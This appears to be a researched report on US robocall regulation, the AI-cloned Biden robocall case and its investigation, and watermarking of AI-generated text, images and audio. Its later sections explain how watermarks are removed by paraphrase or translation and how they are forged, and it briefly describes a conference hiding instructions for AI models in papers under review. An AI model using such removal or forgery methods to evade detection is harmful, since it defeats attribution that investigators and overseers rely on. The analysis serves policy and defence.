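The proposal on customers would tighten an existing know-your-customer (KYC) rule. Phone companies must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal calls off their networks, including knowing their customers, but the FCC has never told them exactly what to check. In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the FCC asks whether phone companies should have to collect every customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second phone number. Customers who make many calls would also have to explain what the service is for and give the internet address they will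 call from. The FCC modelled these questions on the rules for banks and took some of the checks from its 2024 settlement with the phone company Lingo Telecom.

Companies would also have to verify what customers tell them, for example by asking for identity documents or business registration papers. The FCC lists warning signs that should lead to a closer look, such as a virtual office, a brand-new website or payment in cryptocurrency. Companies might have to keep the records for four years after a customer leaves, which is how long the FCC has to act on spoofing and intentional robocall violations.

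The FCC is still only asking questions about most of this, but it has formally proposed a base fine of $2,500 for every illegal call when a phone company has broken the KYC rule. At that rate, the company that served Abramovich could have been fined about $242 billion for his 97 million calls. No small phone company could pay even a tiny part of that. In 2024, the Justice Department settled with a company accused of facilitating billions of illegal robocalls for a $10 million penalty, then suspended the payment because the company didn't have the money, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FCC would still need the Justice Department to sue anyone who refused to pay, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. AT&T*. The $2,500 fine would probably affect larger companies most, because they have assets and a licence to protect but are less likely to depend on robocallers for their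 income.

The second proposal, from May 2026, concerns "upstream" companies, which hand a call to the next company on its route. Phone companies already have to take reasonable steps to ensure that upstream companies don't send them large amounts of illegal traffic. The FCC now wants them to collect and verify information about each upstream company, monitor its calls, and refuse service if it is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls. They would have to keep the records for four years (TransNexus, *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted*, 2026). The proposal would also raise the standards for attestation levels and close gaps in the signing rules, as the FCC (2026) announced before the vote.

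Requiring phone companies to check the upstream companies whose calls they accept would help with the turnover that the tracebacks revealed. A new phone company can reach the public only if an established one agrees to carry its calls. If the established company risked a penalty for accepting a new one without checking it, companies would find it harder to keep starting again under other names.

The July 2026 proposal would make the Database harder to enter. The FCC wants to vet companies before admitting them, find offenders who are already listed, and stop expelled companies from returning. At present it mostly has to catch a bad company after the calls have started.

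None of these three proposals appears to have become a binding rule by early December 2026. The title of the TransNexus article can mislead, because the FCC only adopted a proposal for public comment in May. However, the FCC has adopted rules on who can get phone numbers. These rules matter more now that signatures make it harder to use a false number, since a caller who wants an A attestation needs a real number.

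In December 2025, the FCC required internet-calling companies with older permissions to get phone numbers directly to file new robocall certifications and disclose their owners. It later adopted more certifications, focused on national security, as Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports. In November 2026, it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting American numbers directly, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026).

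| FCC measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership details from companies with older permissions to obtain numbers | December 2025 | Adopted |
| Customer checks and a fine of $2,500 per call | April 2026 | Proposed |
| Checks on upstream phone companies | May 2026 | Proposed |
| Entry checks for the Database | July 2026 | Proposed |
| Scorecard of phone companies' robocall performance | September 2026 | Proposed |
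| National-security certifications for direct access to numbers | November 2026 | Adopted |

The FCC has proposed a scorecard to measure how well phone companies deal with illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). It would let the public compare companies. Until now, much of the evidence on their performance has come from the industry.

### Does the system work?

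If 65% of traced calls had a signature from the company where they started, then STIR/SHAKEN has not kept bad calls off the network. TransNexus argues that a signature on a bad call is still useful because it identifies a company that vouched for the call. Call-screening software can then treat other calls signed by that company as suspect. This argument is good when the same company keeps signing bad calls, but weaker when the signer is new or a hacker has used its system.

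TransNexus, which sells such software and so has an interest in the system, concedes in *Flood of comments received for FCC's proposed KYC rules* (2026) that a small number of prolific signers seem determined to carry bad traffic whatever the rules. It thinks stricter customer checks might not stop them but would make it easier to take action against them. If the problem is concentrated in a few companies, removing them quickly should do more good than collecting better records from all the others.

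Industry representatives mostly argue for enforcement over detailed rules. Rupy told Congress that fraudsters change their route or script as soon as one stops working, while a checklist stays the same. He prefers the present rules, which require "appropriate" measures and let each company decide what those are. His best example is the SIM-box task force, which the companies created even though no regulation required it.

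The FCC replies that some companies have used this freedom to do too little. A fixed minimum also wouldn't prevent a company from doing more. It is harder to decide what a company should get in return for meeting the minimum. Industry groups have suggested a safe harbour, which would protect companies from penalties if they followed FCC guidance. That would give honest companies some certainty, but it could protect a company that collected the right documents and kept carrying robocalls.

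*16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026), from the technology site Techdirt, blames politics, arguing that the government refuses to hold big companies accountable or collect its fines, and that lobbying has filled the rules with loopholes for telemarketers and debt collectors. Rupy holds almost the opposite view of the 1991 act, which he thinks burdens legitimate businesses with complicated rules and lawsuits while criminals ignore it. Techdirt and Rupy are partly talking about different calls. Closing loopholes would reduce unwanted calls from businesses that obey the law, but it would have little effect on fraudsters who already break it.

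Techdirt is right about the fines, but the auto-warranty case shows that the FCC can stop calls without collecting any money. It may not act often enough, though. It expelled eight companies in November 2026 for ignoring tracebacks, while tracebacks the year before had turned up at least 30 new companies every month. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that 49 state attorneys general have sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening the Database.

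The proposal for customer checks has met the most public opposition. In *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Liu and Quintin (2026) argue that the checks would collect vast amounts of personal information from everyone who wants a phone number and still fail to stop unwanted calls. The FCC had received about 332 comments before the June deadline, most of them apparently from individuals. In the sample TransNexus read, people worried about data breaches and pointed out that some callers have good reasons to hide their identity.

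As a compromise, the FCC could require the full checks only for customers who make a lot of calls, since an ordinary person with one phone can't run a robocall campaign. The FCC has asked for views on this. It would spare most of the public, and Abramovich would still have had to identify himself. But robocallers could evade the rule with a SIM box, which divides a large campaign among many SIM cards that each look like an ordinary customer. Checks on people who buy SIM cards in bulk could solve part of that problem, and the FCC has asked phone companies what they already do about such purchases.

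According to the Congressional Research Service, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require phone companies to post a bond before doing business, which might lead the companies and their insurers to take more care over scam traffic. The government would have at least some money available before any illegal call took place, instead of having to look for it years later. A bond would also make it more expensive to open a new phone company every time the FCC closed the last one, though honest small companies would have to pay for it too.

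## The fake Biden call in New Hampshire, 2024

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people received calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to "save your vote for the November election". Anyone who voted in the primary could vote again in November. Phone companies had been signing calls for about two and a half years by then. Investigators learned within about two and a half weeks that the political consultant Steve Kramer was behind the calls. But a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge, and in December 2025 he was still refusing to pay any penalty.

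### How Kramer made the calls

According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer ordered the calls on Friday 19 January from Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. At 8:57 the next morning, he e-mailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician ran it through the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 through a payment app.

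To find a number to display on caller ID, Kramer searched campaign finance filings. He chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, whom the League of Women Voters identifies as Kathy Sullivan. She was treasurer of a group asking people to write in Biden's name, because he was not officially a candidate in the state. Kramer later told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a line telling people to call that number to stop further calls. The company made 9,581 calls that evening, the last at 7:12.

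The authorities heard about the calls quickly because of this choice of number. The first confused voter rang Sullivan at about 6:17, and she complained to the state attorney general the next morning. That same morning, Kramer texted the magician a news story about the calls with the comment "shhhhhhh". According to the magician, Kramer later said that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed, which would often have been true ten years earlier.

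### How investigators found him

Investigators could follow one trail from the recording and another from the phone calls.

| By this date in 2024 | Days after the calls | Who came to light | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | 4 | ElevenLabs | Outside analysis of the audio |
| 26 January | 5 | The account holder (known only to ElevenLabs) | ElevenLabs |
| 31 January | 10 | Lingo Telecom and Life Corporation | Traceback |
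| 7 February | 17 | Voice Broadcasting and Kramer | Life's answer to a subpoena |
| 23 February | 33 | Kramer, in public | The magician |

Balasubramaniyan (2024), chief executive of the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop, named ElevenLabs as the recording's likely source in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, based on the audio alone. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) reported, citing an unnamed person, that ElevenLabs had suspended the creator's account. ElevenLabs presumably found the account in its own records, but those records would have led to the magician rather than to Kramer, who didn't need an account because he had paid the magician to make the recording.

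Pindrop was right in January that the audio came from ElevenLabs, but nobody could have been sure until the magician confessed a month later. PolitiFact reports that Pindrop put the likelihood of ElevenLabs being the source at 99%. *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that ElevenLabs' own detection tool put it at 2%. Other tools couldn't identify the software, and an expert told PolitiFact that no audio detector was reliable enough to recommend.

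Nothing suggests that a watermark or a signed provenance record helped trace the call. The FCC's order mentions neither, and it cites Pindrop's analysis and a news interview with the magician for the link to ElevenLabs. Signed metadata would not have reached the voters, because a phone line carries the sound but not the file. If the software had put a watermark in the sound, it might have survived the call.

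Investigators got Kramer's name by following the phone trail. The Industry Traceback Group found that Lingo Telecom, a Michigan phone company, had put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. In answer to an FCC subpoena, Life said that Voice Broadcasting, which shared owners with Life, had used Life's equipment to make the calls for Kramer. The traceback had ended at Life, one company short of Kramer's own supplier, and investigators needed the subpoena to get further.

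The companies' records also helped prove the harmful intent that the spoofing law requires. In his e-mails, Kramer supplied the recording, the list of voters and the number to display, and set the time of the calls.

The magician was the first to name Kramer publicly, 16 days after the date of Life's answer. He said that Kramer had asked him to delete their e-mails. Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

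### Lingo's signature and settlement

Lingo had signed 3,978 of the calls at level A, vouching that its customer had the right to use Sullivan's number. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo's only basis for this was a one-page form from July 2021, in which Life had promised to identify its own customers and check their numbers. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls by mistake, then that the form was good enough. Life had reported 9,581 calls, but Lingo raised its own count to 13,235 just before the FCC published its notice, too late for the FCC to check the new figure.

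Kevin Rupy, the lawyer who sent Lingo's first replies to the FCC, later argued before Congress for flexible rules over checklists. The form shows what can go wrong with flexible rules, since Lingo had decided for itself how much checking was enough.

The false signatures made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or warn the people receiving them. The signatures didn't prevent the traceback, because Lingo still knew which customer had sent it the calls.

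Lingo and Life had both received earlier warnings about apparently illegal robocalls, according to Telecompetitor. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. TLP's *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom* (2024) explains that other phone companies could refuse all of Lingo's calls if it didn't deal with the illegal traffic within 48 hours, or didn't improve its controls on customers within 14 days. Lingo replied the next day. The threat of blocking may have prevented later calls, but it came two weeks after the primary.

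The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. According to the FCC, Lingo also agreed to collect each business customer's legal name, address, phone number and registration details, with supporting documents. Lingo must confirm what the customer sells, for example from its website or shopfront, and record who is authorised to act for the customer.

The FCC argued that proper customer checks would probably have exposed the hoax. But most of the checks in the settlement establish only that a customer is a real business, which Life was. Checking the number would have been more useful, because Sullivan's phone was on a family account with another phone company. The settlement addresses this separately by requiring Lingo to follow strict procedures when it signs calls.

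### What happened to Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It started with $1,000 per call, doubled this because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious, and multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls it had verified. The fine averaged about $626 per call across all 9,581 calls, around 500 times Adrian Abramovich's average.

Kramer confirmed that he had received notice of the fine but never answered it. The FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department on 3 December 2024 and still listed it among unpaid referrals a year later. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he was still refusing to pay. If the department has five years to sue, as in Abramovich's case, it has until September 2029, and Kramer, like Abramovich, loses nothing by waiting.

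New Hampshire also prosecuted him. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that he faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He could have gone to prison for decades. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reports that prosecutors alleged the message suggested people would lose their November vote if they voted in the primary.

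Kramer admitted arranging the calls and said he had meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, held in defiance of the national Democratic Party. The jury acquitted him on all 22 counts on 13 June 2025. Its reasons aren't public, but they can't have included doubt about who was behind the calls. He had still spent about a year under indictment, a burden that a calculation based only on fines leaves out.

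The League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, had more success with a civil suit. In March 2024, the League, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life. The court refused an early injunction, partly because the request was too vague. The plaintiffs agreed to drop Lingo from the case in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life then settled and promised a compliance plan to keep similar calls off their systems.

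Kramer never appeared. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), he had apparently tried to avoid being served with the court papers. The report, by a magistrate judge, recommended holding him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 robocall act and two state election laws. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the 1991 act and $2,000 under state law, tripled because he had acted knowingly:

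($500 + $2,000) × 3 = $7,500 per voter, or $22,500 for all three.

The court entered judgment for those amounts on 21 November 2025. It also issued an injunction banning Kramer from running similar calls nationwide. The injunction may matter more than the money because a court can punish violations as contempt.

Kramer said he would not pay the voters either. He told a reporter that he had ignored the lawsuit because a jury had already acquitted him. But in August 2024, ten months before the acquittal, the court had recorded his failure to respond. The acquittal would not have protected him anyway, because the civil claims involved different laws and a lower standard of proof.

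Lingo, which had a business to protect, settled within three months of the FCC's proposal. Kramer had been identified just as certainly, but the government and the voters would have to force him to pay.

### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

On 8 February 2024, the day after the date on Life's answer, the FCC confirmed that the 1991 act's limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices cover AI-generated voices. These calls must therefore follow the act's existing rules on consent, identifying the caller and letting people opt out, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act also applies to callers abroad if the person they call is in the United States.

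The ruling made little difference to Kramer's case. His message was a recording, so the act would have covered it as "prerecorded" even if a human impressionist had made it. The court held him liable under the act for calls made 18 days before the ruling. The $6 million fine did not depend on the ruling either, because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* points out, the FCC based its case against him on the false caller ID. The ruling probably matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations, because a company using one might otherwise argue that it had used no recording.

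The ruling added no new way to trace callers, since the original act already required them to identify themselves. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use AI to also disclose that at the start of a call. This would help people who receive calls from honest companies, but a fraudster could ignore it. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's chair at the time, valued the ruling because it let state attorneys general pursue the people behind AI voice calls, though the attorneys general would still have to find those people first.

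### If the recording had travelled another way

Kramer was unusually easy to find. He lived in the United States, had worked in politics for decades and bought his calls from American companies that kept records. Once investigators had his name, he answered a subpoena and gave them an interview of more than two hours.

If Kramer had sent the recording through a messaging app, investigators could not have traced it through the records of Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting, and the FCC would have had no false caller ID to fine him for. Investigators could have asked the app for the sender's account, but they would first have had to distinguish the original sender from everyone who had forwarded the message. Their best chance would have been the recording, because Pindrop could still have recognised the software and ElevenLabs could still have found the magician's account. They would then have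 needed ElevenLabs to name the magician and the magician to name Kramer.

If someone had made the recording with an open-weight model on a private machine abroad, investigators would have had no ElevenLabs account to find. At best, audio analysis would have identified a program that anyone could download. Tracing the phone calls would still have worked if the caller had hired Voice Broadcasting, because Life's answer did not depend on how the recording was made.

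A caller who used a foreign phone company would have been harder to identify, because the traceback might have ended at a company that ignored American subpoenas. The FCC could have told American companies to stop accepting that company's calls, much as it had them block the auto-warranty calls. But the auto-warranty campaign lasted for months, while Kramer's calls took about an hour, so blocking the company afterwards would not have helped the voters who had already heard the message.

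Both trails would have failed if someone abroad had made the recording on their own computer and sent it through an app that kept no useful records. Investigators would then have had to hope for a mistake, a traceable payment, or an accomplice willing to talk. Kramer had an accomplice and left a payment record because he needed help with the cloning, but someone who could run the software alone would not have had to pay or involve anyone else.

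## Watermarks in AI output: SynthID and the marking of Claude's text

Pindrop and ElevenLabs' own detection tool gave different answers about where the fake Biden recording came from, and both relied only on how the audio sounded. A better test would have been possible with a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI company places in its output and that a detector with the right key can find. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot this way since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would mark text from its Claude models. An investigator could use such a mark to identify the company whose tool produced a text but, according to the companies, not the person who used the tool.

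### The green-list scheme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed hiding a pattern in these draws.

Before the model picks each token, the software runs the previous token through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", then raises the scores of all the green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often. If the company mixes a secret key into the hash, only someone with the key can reconstruct the lists.

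The boost matters only where several next words are plausible. After "Barack", the word "Obama" is so likely that the boost makes almost no difference, even if "Obama" is on the red list. This preserves the meaning of the text, but a passage of such predictable words carries hardly any watermark.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone writing without the key will use green tokens only as often as chance allows, so if the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. If it actually contains G, the test is

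z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which measures how far the count is above the expected number, in standard deviations. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold slightly lower, at z = 4, and detected 98.4% of marked passages of 200 tokens. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, typically where the model reproduced memorised human writing.

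The figure of one in 90,000 is calculated as if each token were a separate coin toss, but real text contains repeated phrases. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human journalist who writes the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested counting each repeated phrase only once. Even so, the real error rate has to be measured. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z-test wrongly flagged 56 of 500 texts in one trial and 12 of 500 in another, more than the theory allowed.

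### How SynthID-Text works

The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, which can make the writing slightly worse. Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid this. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a knockout tournament between possible next tokens.

The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random-looking number. It uses this number to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. In a three-round tournament, it then draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. In each round, it pairs the remaining candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher score for that round, breaking ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. The researchers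 generally used 30 rounds.

A one-round tournament shows why this leaves the model's word choices unchanged on average. Suppose the model considers "grey" and "overcast" equally likely, and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. The software draws two candidates, and "overcast" can win only if both are "overcast". That happens 25% of the time, so "grey" wins the other 75%. In another sentence the scores will be reversed, and "overcast" will win 75% of the time. Over many sentences, each word still appears half the time.

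The detector recalculates the scores and takes their average over the whole text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In the example, the two words have different scores half the time, and the winner then has a 1 in three cases out of four. Both words have a 1 another quarter of the time. The average for marked text is therefore

½ × ¾ + ¼ × 1 = 0.625.

If the model has only one sensible word to choose, all the candidates are the same and the average stays at 0.5. As with the green list, the detector needs a fairly long text in which the model often had several sensible words to choose from.

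Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by sending some Gemini users' questions to a model that watermarked its text and others to one that did not. Across about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google published only the totals.

### Images and sound

An image has millions of pixel values that software can alter slightly without anyone noticing. Older watermarking methods change the pixels, or the image's mathematical components, after the image is finished. Some newer ones add the mark while the model is producing the image. In *CLaW* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one neural network turns a string of bits into a faint pattern, which the software adds during the last tenth of generation. A second network, trained on images that have been compressed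 or otherwise altered, reads the bits back.

Audio watermarks similarly change the sound wave in ways too small to hear, but a phone line removes much of the sound that could carry the mark.

Google uses the SynthID name for its marks on text, images, audio and video, according to United Nations University. Android Authority reports that OpenAI has adopted SynthID for its images. Claude doesn't generate audio or video, and its image files carry signed metadata instead of a watermark, so Anthropic's watermark covers only text.

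### The marking of Claude's text

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with a European Union rule on marking AI content that took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. The mark is on by default, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that users can't turn it off. Anthropic has since added it to many older models, though some may not carry it reliably under certain settings.

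Anthropic says the mark adds no hidden characters, has no practical effect on quality, and contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. It expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Code generally carries less of the mark than prose, because replacing one term with another often breaks a program.

A match means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press officer who used Claude to clean up or translate a human draft could end up with a document marked as AI. The warning is right about translation, because Claude chooses every word of the translated text. Proofreading carries less risk because, as Anthropic explained two days later, a few corrected commas and spellings usually give the detector too little to find.

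Most people can't check a text for the mark. Anthropic offers the detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and plans to widen access, according to its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Stellman (2026) wrote in late November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys.

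Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that dozens of people had posted about cancelling their subscriptions over the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four of them. Anthropic said it had seen no broader trend. A tool advertised as removing the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

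Nemecek and colleagues sorted the users' objections into four claims: that the mark makes Claude's output worse, that it secretly identifies people, that anyone can remove it, and that nobody can escape it. The last two contradict each other. The researchers think people assumed the worst because Anthropic had given them almost no way to check its assurances. Checks so far have supported one assurance that outsiders could test, that the text contains no hidden characters.

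### An outside test of the method

Nemecek and colleagues ran Google's public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They could not test Claude itself because Anthropic has not released matching outputs with and without the watermark.

For each of 500 open-ended questions, the researchers generated three answers. The first had the watermark, the second had no watermark but used the same seed (the number that starts the software's random draws), and the third had no watermark and a different seed. Any two answers from a language model will differ somewhat, so the third answer let them compare the watermark's effect with ordinary variation. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

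| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how predictable the prose was (perplexity) | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| The same, from changing only the seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Share of comparisons won by marked prose (50% = no difference) | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Correct programs, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
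| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Detection score for code (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark affected prose no more than a change of seed did. A language model judged the prose, so human readers might still notice something it missed. The watermark lowered the correctness of Llama's code by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on Gemma's. These results support the users who worried about code only slightly, if at all, at least for this version of the method.

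The detection results matter more for enforcement. Nemecek and colleagues allowed the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, a far looser standard than one in 90,000, and it still missed about three in five marked passages of 200 tokens. The green-list scheme did much better at that length, but its mark distorts the model's choices. Google's trained detector may do better than the simple average the researchers used, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how strong a mark Claude's text carries.

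On code, the detector did little better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Malicious software written with an AI model would therefore be unlikely to carry a detectable watermark.

### From the tool to the user

A watermark like Claude's shows only whether a text matches Anthropic's key. If it does, police know which company to ask for records, but they still depend on that company to find the account. A company could search its stored conversations for the text, but Dathathri and colleagues note that keeping every conversation raises privacy concerns.

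A company could also build the user's identity into the mark with a "multi-bit" watermark, which hides each user's unique number in the text. A company with 1.2 billion users would need 31-bit numbers, because 30 bits allow only about 1.07 billion values.

The other option is to give each user a separate key. The company would then test a suspicious text against all 1.2 billion keys to see which one matches. But at the error rate from the first example, this would produce

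1,200,000,000 × 1/90,000 ≈ 13,000 false matches.

The real user would be hidden among about 13,000 innocent ones. The company would need a longer text to tell them apart. If 65% of the tokens are green, as before, a text of 500 tokens gives

z = (325 − 250) / √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.7.

An unmarked text reaches that score in about one of every 100 billion tests, so testing it against 1.2 billion keys would produce a false match for roughly one text in 80. At 400 tokens, the same search would produce about one false match per text. SynthID-Text would probably need much longer passages than these, because the detector missed so many marked texts in the outside test. Many threats, fake reviews and scam messages are far shorter than 500 tokens.

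The possibility of separate keys also prevents outsiders from confirming Anthropic's statement that its mark doesn't identify users. Nemecek and colleagues point out that text marked with one shared key looks the same to an outsider as text marked with a different key for each customer. There is no evidence that Anthropic uses separate keys, but to prove that it doesn't, the company would have to let an independent auditor inspect how it manages its keys.

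### What user-level marks can do

Researchers have made quick progress on watermarks that carry a user's number. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid 36 bits in 200 tokens without changing the model's probabilities and recovered the whole message 91.7% of the time, more than three times the rate of the best earlier method that also left the probabilities unchanged. Thirty-six bits are enough to number 1.2 billion users, and giving each user a separate key instead would require more than twice as much text.

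The remaining 8.3% of messages could be traced to the wrong person. With 31-bit numbers, more than half of all possible values would belong to real users, so a misread number would often match an innocent person. With 36 bits there are about 69 billion possible values, and fewer than 2% would belong to anyone. If the company assigns them at random, a misread number would usually match no user. At PURA's failure rate, about one text in 700 would be traced to the wrong user, compared with about one in 20 if 31-bit numbers failed as often. A company should therefore use more bits than it needs to give every user a number.

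Images can hold longer marks. Song and colleagues gave each of a million simulated users a 48-bit code and accepted a match if at least 44 bits agreed. They traced 98.5% of marked images to the right user and wrongly matched 0.05% of unmarked ones. Requiring 45 bits reduced the false matches to 0.01% and the traced images to 97.3%. In a separate test, they still traced at least 96% of images on average after common changes such as compression and cropping. When somebody photographed the image on a screen, the decoder recovered only about 84% of the bits, or 40 out of 48, so a typical photograph would fall short of the 44 needed.

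These results would not carry over directly to a service with 1.2 billion users. A random string of 48 bits matches any one user's code in at least 44 places about once in 1.3 billion tries. With a million users, fewer than one unmarked image in a thousand would falsely match a user's code, which is close to what Song and colleagues measured. With 1.2 billion users, there would be nearly one false match per unmarked image on average. A service of that size would need longer codes or a much stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold would miss more of the altered images.

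### Removing a mark

Light editing does not reliably remove a text watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that even someone who knew the green lists could change 200 tokens of a strongly marked 1,000-token text and still leave a z-score of about 6.3. To remove the mark, that person would have to change about a quarter of the text.

Rewording the whole text is much more effective. In *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026) tested a version of the green-list scheme that used a stronger mark for requests likely to lead to misuse. The detector found 97.5% of unaltered marked texts across all types of request. For the misuse-prone requests, it found only 17% of texts reworded by one paraphrasing program and 14% of those reworded by another. The stronger mark clearly helped, since the detector found only about 3% with the better of two standard settings, but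 detection remained far below the researchers' target of 50%.

Nemecek and colleagues also cite research in which text watermarks did not survive translation. They cite a theoretical result, too, which suggests that no watermark can both preserve the text's quality and be permanent, because an attacker who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can eventually remove it. A person who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

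A removable watermark can still catch people who don't think about it. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cruder trap that the machine-learning conference ICML used in 2026. To catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI use, the conference hid instructions for AI models in the papers under review. Anyone who knew about the instructions could easily have removed them, but the conference still identified hundreds of violations. Steve Kramer, who reportedly thought nobody could trace his spoofed calls, might have been just as careless about a watermark. A professional fraud ring that loses money whenever its accounts are closed has more reason to learn how to remove one.

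### Forging a mark

Someone forges a watermark by getting a detector to accept content that the AI company's model did not produce. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of watermarks like SynthID-Text. Guo and colleagues note that some attacks on the green-list scheme depend on its lasting preference for certain tokens, so they don't work against watermarks that leave the probabilities unchanged. Other attacks may still work against those watermarks.

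Making a mark harder to remove can make forgery easier. Aremu and colleagues explain that a mark that survives harmless edits will also survive edits that change the meaning. Someone could therefore turn a harmless marked text into a threatening one that still carries the mark.

A forged mark that identifies only the tool puts the blame for the text on the AI company. If the mark identifies the user, an innocent person could face a police investigation over text they didn't write. An offender might even prefer a system with user-level marks, because forging one would give investigators a convincing false suspect.

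Guan and colleagues designed a system that puts a digitally signed user identifier into each AI image, so a forger without the company's signing key can't invent a valid one. But a signature can't show whether a genuine identifier was copied from somewhere else, or whether the account holder was the person using the account.

For text, Aremu and colleagues describe a defence in which the company marks each response with one of several keys, chosen at random, and accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. Under certain assumptions, a forger who can't tell the keys apart succeeds with a probability of at most (1 − 1/K)^(K−1) per attempt, where K is the number of keys. This limit is 50% with two keys and stays above about 37% however many the company adds. The true success rate could be lower, but such a weak guarantee would give little protection to someone accused because of a match.

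### Could a match be proof in court?

A match would be most useful as support for other evidence. Suppose phone records already point to one suspect, and the police test a threatening text against that person's key alone. The chance of a false match is then about one in 90,000. If the police have no suspect and search all 1.2 billion keys, they would expect about 13,000 false matches at the same score. A prosecutor who cited only the "one in 90,000" figure in the second case would badly mislead the jury, which would also need to know how many keys the police had tried.

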